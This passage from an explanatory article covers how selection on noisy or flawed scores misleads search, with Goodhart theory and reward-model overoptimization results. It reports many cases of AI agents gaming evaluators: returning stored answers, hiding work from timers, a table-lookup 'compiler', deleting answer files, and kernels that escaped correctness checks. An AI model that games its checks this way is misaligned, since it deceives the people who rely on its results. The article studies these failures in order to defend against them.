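All three winning scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy between the validation and test questions, and all did worse on the test than the majority vote, which lost only about 5%. The 2025 questions are probably harder, and the majority vote's loss roughly measures how much harder, since nobody had chosen it for its validation score. The winners' additional loss probably comes from selection.

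Gideoni and colleagues then evaluated the scaffolds ten times instead of three. All three winners had lower validation accuracies than the searches had recorded. Best-of-N had seemed the best of the three searches, but its lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating the one from best-of-N.

The size of the noise makes this plausible. According to the paper, it would take more than 60 repetitions of each question to reduce the standard deviation of a typical accuracy to 0.5 points. Noise falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so with three repetitions the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. Among 50 equally good scaffolds, the winner would then look about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, better than it was, about as much as the additional loss. The experiment covers only one contest and one small model, so it is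 better evidence about noisy selection than about which search method is best.

### Public gains and private losses on ALE-Bench

Repeating the same questions reduces the effect of random variation in the answers on a candidate's score, but the candidate may still happen to suit those questions. This can mislead a search even when its scores are stable. Gideoni and colleagues saw no need for repeated evaluation on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, because its public scores vary little. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, found that those scores can still be poor predictors of performance on new test cases.

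Their dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of four program-evolution systems. On the ALE-Bench problems, the systems could see only a program's score on public test cases. The researchers took the programs that had successively set the best public score in each run and scored them again on the private cases that AtCoder, the contest organiser, uses for judging. They measured the change from the first program to the last in points on AtCoder's rating scale. These are the results for five of the ten problems:

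| Problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2,194 |
| ahc016 | −1 | +5 | +2 | +7 |
| ahc024 | 0 | no result | +1,606 | −1,610 |
| ahc027 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| ahc046 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

On ahc024, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, so both runs would have looked successful from those scores alone. On the private cases, however, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

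In nine of the 30 combinations of run and problem that the paper counts, the private score fell even though the public score rose. About as many improved on both, and the rest did not change on the private cases. The text says that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but the paper's counts give three: EvoX on 3 of 8, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6. However, the nine cases include losses of one and three points, and only three losses exceed 200. There are also too few runs to tell whether ShinkaEvolve has a weakness on ahc024 or just had one bad run. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the system did.

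### Repeated evaluation and cascades

The simplest remedy for random noise is to measure each candidate several times and use the average. With a fixed budget, this means trying fewer candidates. For the earlier example, with a true standard deviation of 1 point and noise of 3 points, 450 evaluations could be divided as follows:

| Candidates | Evaluations of each | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's true lead |
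|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 150 | 3 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 9 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 15 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The division with the highest winning score produces the worst winner. But repetition soon becomes expensive. Gideoni and colleagues say that evaluating one scaffold usually costs $1 to $10, and 60 repetitions per question would cost 20 times as much as the usual three. They recommend basing final results on at least 300 answers, or ten repetitions of a 30-question contest.

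Repeating an evaluation even once can be useful. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a language-model agent that was improving prompts for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. When the agent reran validation on its best candidate, the score was 4.2 points lower. It then decided to trust only consistent gains of 3 to 5 points.

An evaluation cascade saves money by re-evaluating only the promising candidates. Gideoni and colleagues suggest scoring every scaffold on a small set and rescoring the top 20% on a larger one, which they estimate costs half as much as using the larger set for all. In the example, evaluating all 50 candidates once and the ten leaders nine more times takes 140 evaluations. By a rough calculation, the winner's true score is then about 1.45 points above average, compared with 1.1 if the 140 evaluations are split equally among all 50 candidates. The reported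 score should come only from fresh evaluations, because the first one includes the luck that helped the candidate reach the top ten.

The main drawback of a cascade is that it can discard good candidates early. In the example, the candidate that is truly the best of the 50 has only about a 45% chance of reaching the top ten.

The short first test also has to predict the result of full training. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) examined a search that scored candidates after one epoch of training (a single pass through the data) and measured the final outcome after 20. The two results had a correlation of 0.76 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, but −0.02 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On CIFAR-10, a brute-force search that picked the highest of thousands of one-epoch scores had the best average selection score of five methods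 but the worst average final outcome. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion about brute force, but selecting candidates with a first test that has no correlation to the final outcome is no better than choosing at random.

### Probability of dominance

Average scores can hide large differences between runs. Gideoni and colleagues imagine one scaffold that always gets 20% of questions right and another that gets 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the tenth. The erratic scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons out of ten. The researchers therefore propose ranking candidates by their probability of dominance:

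P(A₁ > A₂, A₃, …, A_M)

This is the probability that one run of candidate A₁ scores higher than one run of each of its competitors, with credit for a tie split among the top scorers. Estimating it requires several runs of every candidate. The number of ways to pick one run from each candidate grows exponentially with the number of candidates, so the program draws combinations at random instead of checking them all.

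Best-of-N with both a cascade and this criterion found a scaffold that beat all those chosen without them. The scaffold did about as well on the test as the majority vote over ten answers, which needed no search. Because the researchers changed both at once, the result does not show how much the new criterion contributed.

However, the criterion can favour erratic candidates when there are many competitors. If the erratic scaffold competes against 20 scaffolds that always score 20%, it still wins 10% of the time. The others split the remaining wins, at 4.5% each, so the erratic scaffold now ranks first. A well-measured average is the better criterion if the goal is to answer the most questions correctly over many runs.

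### Held-out sets and their reuse

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of performance for a candidate that developers have already chosen. If they instead score several candidates on it and keep the best, the held-out score becomes another noisy selection score.

In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a scaffold optimiser on five benchmarks. Every winner had a lower pass rate on held-out tasks than on the tasks used in the search. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers scored each version's three best scaffolds on the held-out tasks and reported the highest result, which they acknowledge is partly selection on the held-out set. The smaller of these two held-out sets has 400 questions, so choosing the best of three scaffolds adds at most about two percentage points, while choosing the best of 50 could add more than five.

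A safer procedure uses separate data for the search and for the final choice. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) did this in *AIRA2* with an agent that evolves solutions to machine-learning competitions. They used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the winner afterwards. They hid the labels of the last two parts from the agent. The drawback is that a fifth of the labelled data could not be used for training.

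Earlier work found that choosing the final solution by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the share of runs that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the loss from using validation scores, because choosing by test score also favours solutions that were lucky on the test. With the new procedure, results kept improving as the search went on. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, caused the apparent overfitting in earlier systems.

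Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give limits on how much reuse can distort a score. If a search could end with any of M candidates, and n examples determine each candidate's accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ all M measured accuracies are within

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of the true ones. M counts every candidate that the search might have produced if the feedback had been different, because each reply influences what the search tries next. Detailed numerical scores allow an enormous number of such paths.

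The "ladder" mechanism reduces this number by revealing only whether a new model beats the best one so far. With 5,000 examples, 50 consultations and at most seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. Lowering the seventh model's limit to 2.4 points would take about four times as many examples.

Actual overfitting is often much smaller than these worst-case limits. In experiments on eight datasets, agents that developed machine-learning models did at least as well with the ladder's yes-or-no replies as with full scores. New agents without access to the validation data could also largely reproduce the best results from descriptions of 32 tokens (short pieces of text). Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies are mostly short lists of familiar choices, which can encode little about the peculiarities of a validation set.

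This protection failed when the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce those advantages.

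## How selection finds loopholes in the score

Repeated measurement reduces the effect of luck on a score, but it does not correct a flaw in the evaluator. A score exploit is a candidate that scores highly because of such a flaw, without having the quality the designers wanted. Researchers also call this behavior reward hacking or specification gaming.

### Why the loophole often comes first

Selection cannot distinguish an exploit from a genuine solution with the same score. Which appears first depends on how often the variation operator produces each. If one mutation in 1,000 produces an exploit and one in 100,000 produces a genuine solution, the search will find the exploit first about 99 times out of 100. Lehman, Clune and colleagues write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the desired outcome.

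Offspring can inherit the feature that triggers a flaw in the score, so they score highly too. As in premature convergence, copies of the top-scoring candidate soon fill the population, and candidates that were slowly approaching a genuine solution die out. In terms of the breeder's equation, an exploit can have a heritability close to 1, whereas a lucky score has low heritability.

Best-of-N sampling can also return an exploit, but the whole exploit has to appear in a single independent sample. When candidates inherit from earlier ones, an exploit that takes several steps can develop gradually if each step raises the score.

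### Cases from digital evolution

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories about evolution experiments with surprising results, and chose the best 32 of 90 submissions. The collection therefore shows what kinds of exploits occur, but not how often.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and scored well by falling over, and some somersaulted to get further. A tall body can fall without the coordinated limbs that walking requires. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

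Peter Krcah wanted similar creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that did not move. He then scored the height above the ground reached by the block that had started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked off and toppled head first, so the foot of the pole swung up. Some scored nearly ten times higher than before without jumping.

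GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers applied it to a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the evaluator gave every candidate a perfect score. The others benefited without inheriting the exploit because they shared the same evaluator. Once all scores are equal, selection has no further effect.

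Charles Ofria's experiment had no explicit score. His digital organisms copied themselves, and they could do so faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms adapt to harmful mutations, so he tried to exclude mutations that raised the replication rate. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. The test environment always provided the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms passed the test but replicated quickly in the normal environment.

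Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. Organisms evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Repeating the test would have made passing harder but not impossible. An organism that performs the task half the time passes all of ten independent tests about once in 1,000 attempts, but one that performs it a tenth of the time passes them all in 35% of attempts. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

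Lehman and colleagues report that researchers could usually fix such problems once they noticed them. Many of these exploits were easy to notice because anyone watching could see, for example, that a creature was falling over instead of walking.

### The leaky verifier in AlphaEvolve

Exploits are harder to notice when the candidates are long programs or mathematical objects. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs, to 67 mathematical problems. It describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in how a problem was set up instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was a leaky verifier, a check that accepts some invalid solutions.

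Their example concerns global constraints such as positivity. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1. A computer cannot test infinitely many points, so the verifier might test only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes this check because it equals zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere between them. A finer grid catches this function, but a function that oscillates faster would pass the finer grid too. The designers can close the gap by accepting only step functions, which are constant on each of a finite number of intervals. The verifier then only has to check the height of each step.

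*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacking a frequent failure pattern. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. Random changes to single characters would hardly ever produce that exploit, but a language model can write it in one edit. Before each run, another language model checked the planned evaluation for weaknesses, using a list of known exploits. It caught common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during the runs.

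### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into kernels, and an evolutionary search then made the kernels faster (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer*). The search scored kernels by running time, provided their output matched PyTorch's. Of 250 operations, 186 ran at least as fast as before, and their median speed-up was 1.52 times. For some operations, the reported speed-up was 50 times or more.

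Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Four days after the report, an update to the article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quoted a statement in which Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let some kernels escape the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels.

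Such an exploit could spread through the search in two ways. In each round, the language models were given examples to build on: up to five kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest. A kernel with a false speed-up would have come last, as the best example. The system also archived successful kernels and used them as examples for other operations, so an exploit found on one operation could spread to another.

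Sakana later revised the paper and built a stricter benchmark. The new version, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes kernels that pass the checks of the original benchmark, KernelBench, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Another team still checked Sakana's published kernels for exploits when comparing its own results with them in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). For each problem, it used the fastest kernel in which it found no exploit.

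*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) shows how many loopholes a simple speed test can have. Some agents wrote kernels that computed the result once, during the correctness check, and returned the stored answer during the timed run. Others moved the work to background threads that the timer did not measure, or returned objects that did the calculation only when the evaluator compared them with the correct answer. The benchmark's developers responded by running several correctness checks on random inputs and clearing part of the processor's memory before each timed run.

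### Search strategy and model capability in SpecBench

Exploits could come from the search, which keeps whatever scores best, or from the language model that writes the candidates. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared both. It has 30 large programming tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that check features one at a time, but not the held-out tests, which check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The benchmark measures the gap between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

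Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents with three search strategies. AIDE builds a tree of candidates and extends the best ones. Autoresearch improves one program step by step and keeps the best version so far. Linear also improves one program but returns the last version, regardless of its score. (The researchers work at Weco AI, which also develops AIDE.)

Nearly all combinations passed almost all visible tests. For the agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies. Linear does not choose among versions by their scores, so most of this gap must come from the way the agent writes code to pass the visible tests. The gap varied more across strategies for the other two agents. It was largest under Autoresearch for Codex and under AIDE for OpenCode.

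Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest models had one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search strategy matters less than the model's capability. The comparison doesn't prove that capability is the cause, since the models also differ in how developers trained them.

A large gap can arise without a deliberate exploit. Zhao and colleagues examined the programs and found that such exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its parts did not share information about columns and tables.

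In one case, however, selection clearly favored an exploit. Codex was working with AIDE to write a compiler for the programming language C. The search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later candidate contained no compiler and instead looked up the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a table of 2,900 lines. AIDE selected this candidate, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

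Longer searches can make the problem worse. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents optimised 43 kernels for up to 100 steps. The gap between the share of kernels that ran faster in isolation and the share that sped up the training of a complete model grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. This gap overstates the number of exploits, since a kernel can be faster without noticeably speeding up the whole training run, but most of the later gains in the score still had no practical value.

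### Exact verification

The most reliable defence is an evaluator that accepts only correct solutions. Georgiev and colleagues came close to this when they searched for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite spaces whose size depends on a prime number. AlphaEvolve's score measured the size of its constructions for many large primes, but the researchers wanted a result for infinitely many. Deep Think, a language-model system, wrote a proof for a three-dimensional construction, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

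In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand. Most software and nearly all learned behaviour are even further from being formally proved correct.

Exact verification also checks only the property that someone has specified. GenProg's empty list would satisfy a specification that requires only that the output be in order, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by a well-tested physical model. The search put all the atoms in the same place. After the physicists corrected the model, the next results violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

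### Held-out tests as a defence

Held-out tests can reveal exploits that depend on the visible tests, such as the stored answers in the fake compiler, but not a flaw that both sets of tests share. If neither set had checked whether a sorting program returns all its items, a program that returned an empty list would have passed both.

Developers can also add harder tests to the visible set, but Zhao and colleagues found mixed results. When they added tests that combine features, the gap for one database fell from 35 to 9 percentage points. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it hardly changed. More tests seem to help when the agent could build the right program but has too little information about what is missing.

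Another option is to select on scores that the candidates never see. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evolved agents that improve code. Each agent worked with public scores, but the researchers' system selected agents by how well their solutions did on hidden data. On kernel tasks not used for selection, the share of exploits fell from 55% (21 of 38) for the first agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the last. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the researchers did not compare these agents with agents selected on public scores. They also could not identify which changes to the agent caused the decline. One of those changes was an instruction to prefer solutions that generalise to hidden tests.

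### Inspecting candidates before they become parents

Vesper, a program-evolution system, uses a second agent to stop exploits from spreading (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*). This agent reads the code of each scored candidate and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Candidates it flags cannot become parents.

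Vesper was tested on a standard problem, placing 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the sum cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Without the inspector, the highest raw scores with the stronger of two models were above 10 billion. In half of the runs, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

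| Model | Database | Inspector | Candidates per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
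| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the inspector improved the stronger model's results, but their figures do not support this. With the inspector, the best valid score was the same or lower. For the runs without an inspector, they ignored all scores above 3, which was enough to remove the impossible results. Exploits could apparently still become parents in those runs, yet the search found equally good solutions. Vesper's division of candidates into five separate populations may have limited the damage. The inspector also used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates. With only two runs per setting and one problem, the experiment can't show whether inspection helps in general. A score limit works only if someone knows the highest possible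 score and the exploits exceed it.

SpecBench and Vesper measure different things, which is why the stronger model's higher rate of exploits in Vesper only seems to contradict the smaller gaps of stronger models in SpecBench. Most of the gap in SpecBench came from incomplete programs, which stronger models write less often, while Vesper's inspector looked for programs that manipulate the evaluator. A comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the research institute MIRI, cites several sources that found exploits were involving more steps and more complex ones.

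An inspector's ability to stop an exploit depends on whether it misses exploits at random or consistently misses certain kinds. In a population of 100 with tournaments of k = 2, an exploit with the top score leaves about two copies per generation. If the inspector misses a random 10% of exploits, only 0.2 copies get through on average, and the lineage soon ends. With k = 10, the exploit leaves about ten copies and one gets through on average, so the lineage may survive. But if the inspector always misses a certain kind of exploit, it also misses every copy, and the exploit spreads as if there were no inspection. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 54 types of exploits on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of exploits.

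The evaluator is part of the score, so the search can exploit it too. This happened in Rainbow Teaming, which used MAP-Elites to search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that an early version used a second model as the evaluator, scoring how unsafe each answer was. Some evolved prompts were so unusual that the evaluator classified safe answers as unsafe, and the search kept those prompts as successes. The developers then switched to a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to exploit.

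## What happens to an imperfect score under strong selection

A score that tracks quality well among ordinary candidates can track it poorly among the highest-scoring ones. Whether stricter selection still helps depends mainly on how often large scoring errors occur and whether they tend to occur in low-quality candidates.

### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose a candidate's score is U = V + X, where V is the quality the score is meant to measure and X is the error. The error includes both the random noise behind the optimizer's curse and lasting flaws in the scoring, such as extra points for long answers. The question is what happens to the average V of the selected candidates as the cutoff on U rises.

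If V and X are independent and both normally distributed, the shrinkage formula applies, and V rises on average by a fixed fraction of any increase in U. With equal variances, this fraction is one half. Stronger selection therefore always raises V on average, but by less than it raises U.

The outcome is different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. One example is an error with density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). Like a standard normal error, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but its probability of exceeding a large x is roughly proportional to 1/x³. The table compares the two errors when V is standard normal.

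| Score U | Average quality with normal error | Average quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, average quality peaks near a score of 3. About one candidate in 60 scores above 3, and about one in 4,500 scores above 10. Candidates scoring above 10 are on average only slightly better than a random one.

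When quality and error are both normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely combines a quality of 5 with an error of 5. That combination is about 70 billion times as likely as an average quality with an error of 10. When the error is heavy-tailed, it exceeds 10 about once in 4,800 candidates, while quality exceeds 5 only once in 3.5 million, so nearly all very high scores come from ordinary candidates with huge errors.

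Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this holds for a broad class of distributions. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the population average as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error is instead thinner than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

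### When errors depend on quality

Errors in practice are rarely independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the effect for normal variables. If quality has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then the average quality of candidates above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that quality varies more than the error, which makes the fraction always positive. Without this assumption, the fraction can be negative, and selection can then do harm even with a light tail. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25, so candidates with a score of 4 are on average 1 point worse than the population. This could happen if an evaluator gave many points for padding that made answers worse.

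Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that a weak correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring candidates is not necessarily a warning sign. In a case they call benign, quality and error are independent normal variables with equal variance. The correlation is then only about 0.14 among candidates that score above 10, but their average quality is still above 5.

Strong selection can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where quality is a standard normal variable. Candidates with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. High scores then come almost entirely from the middle group. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the selected candidates approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because a candidate near the top of that group needs a smaller error to reach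 a high score. Either way, selection fails to find the excellent candidates.

When heavy-tailed errors depend on quality, selection can be as harmful as possible. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors occur where quality is close to 0. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², candidates that score above 30 have an average quality of about 1/900. With a lighter tail of 1/x³, the average falls to about 1/27,000, because only worse candidates can have errors that large. The outcome here depends less on how heavy the tail is than on which candidates have the large errors.

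### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection to the goal:

- Regressional: selecting for high scores also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection reaches candidates for which the relationship between score and quality differs from the one observed earlier. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.
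- Causal: an intervention changes the score without the expected effect on the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades directly.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure. In a well-known and possibly invented story, colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The V plus X model covers only regressional failures if the error is independent of quality, but it can also describe extremal failures if the error depends on quality. It does not cover candidates that change the evaluator, like the repair program that deleted the answer files, or candidates that anticipate how the evaluator will judge them.

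A statistical discount, such as the shrinkage formula, can correct for regressional failures when the distributions are known. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

### Measuring the pressure of best-of-N

Researchers often measure selection pressure by how far it moves the distribution of outputs from the original. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) under the new distribution P, where Q is the original. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

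For best-of-N, the divergence follows from the ranks of the candidates. Give every possible response a rank u from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, so that a random response has a uniformly distributed rank. The highest of N ranks has the density N·u^(N−1), and the divergence is

∫ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
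| Divergence in nats | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 12.8 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model gives one good and one bad answer with equal probability, selecting from any number of draws can at most double the frequency of the good answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that the N draws almost never contain duplicates.

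The best-of-n bound does not apply to searches with inheritance, which can exert much more selection pressure with the same number of evaluations. The 20-bit search described earlier takes about 59 attempts on average to find its one target string. Moving from a uniform distribution over 2^20 strings to certainty on one of them is a divergence of 13.9 nats, whereas best-of-59 reaches at most 3.1 nats.

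### The 2022 experiments on reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as selection on a learned score becomes stronger. The score came from a reward model, which is trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. A language model from the GPT-3 series then wrote N answers to each prompt, the proxy chose one, and the gold model scored it.

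The proxy score kept rising with N, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

R = d(α − βd)

fitted the average gain in gold score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If the peak is at N = 10, the whole gain is lost at about N = 740. If it is at N = 100, this takes about five million draws. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to N = 60,000.

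Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score than a smaller one and gained less from selection, but both scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to increase the proxy score. The gold score again rose and then fell, but along a different curve and at much larger divergences. The risk at a given divergence in nats therefore depends on the method.

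Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall described by α to regressional failure and most of the decline described by β to extremal failure. Independent normal noise could explain the shortfall but not the decline. Kwa and colleagues later found that open reward models seemed to have light-tailed scores and concluded that the decline probably happened because error and quality were not independent.

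The gold model was an imperfect stand-in for human judges. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave 0.48 to the best of 10 answers, "A sponge", and 0.55 to the best of 30,000, which was about potholes. The experiment measured how far the proxy departed from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departed from human judgement.

### Can quality fall and then recover?

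*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem under which quality has at most one turning point as N grows. Quality could rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If this always held, developers could stop increasing N at the first clear decline after an initial rise.

The theorem is too general as stated, because it allows any bounded relationship between proxy score and quality. Suppose a response with rank u has quality 27u − 48u² + 25u³. Quality then rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases. The winner's expected quality is 3.75 at N = 1, 4.00 at N = 2, 3.78 at N = 10 and 3.95 at N = 100, so it has two turning points. It has at most one turning point if average quality changes direction no more than once as the proxy score rises. That condition is plausible for many reward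 models, but developers would have to check it.

### What a reward model's average error leaves out

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on typical responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, examined what this average can guarantee. Besides the mean squared error ε², their result depends on coverage, a number C that is large if the desired responses are rare in the original model. If the aim is to match the best 1% of its responses, C is 100. For any selection method, there is then a case in which the result falls short of this aim by at least

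¼ · √(C · ε²).

With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and a typical error of 0.05, the worst-case shortfall is 0.125. More computing can't remove it because the reward model doesn't contain the missing information. The researchers note that their measure of error may make the bounds too pessimistic.

A reward model with a small average error can also overrate a few responses, which best-of-N then tends to select. Suppose a reward model is perfect except for one response in 1,000, which it rates a full point too high. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.03, but 1,000 draws have a 63% chance of including at least one such response. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a critical value, even if a well-chosen N works well.

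### Limiting and hedging the selection

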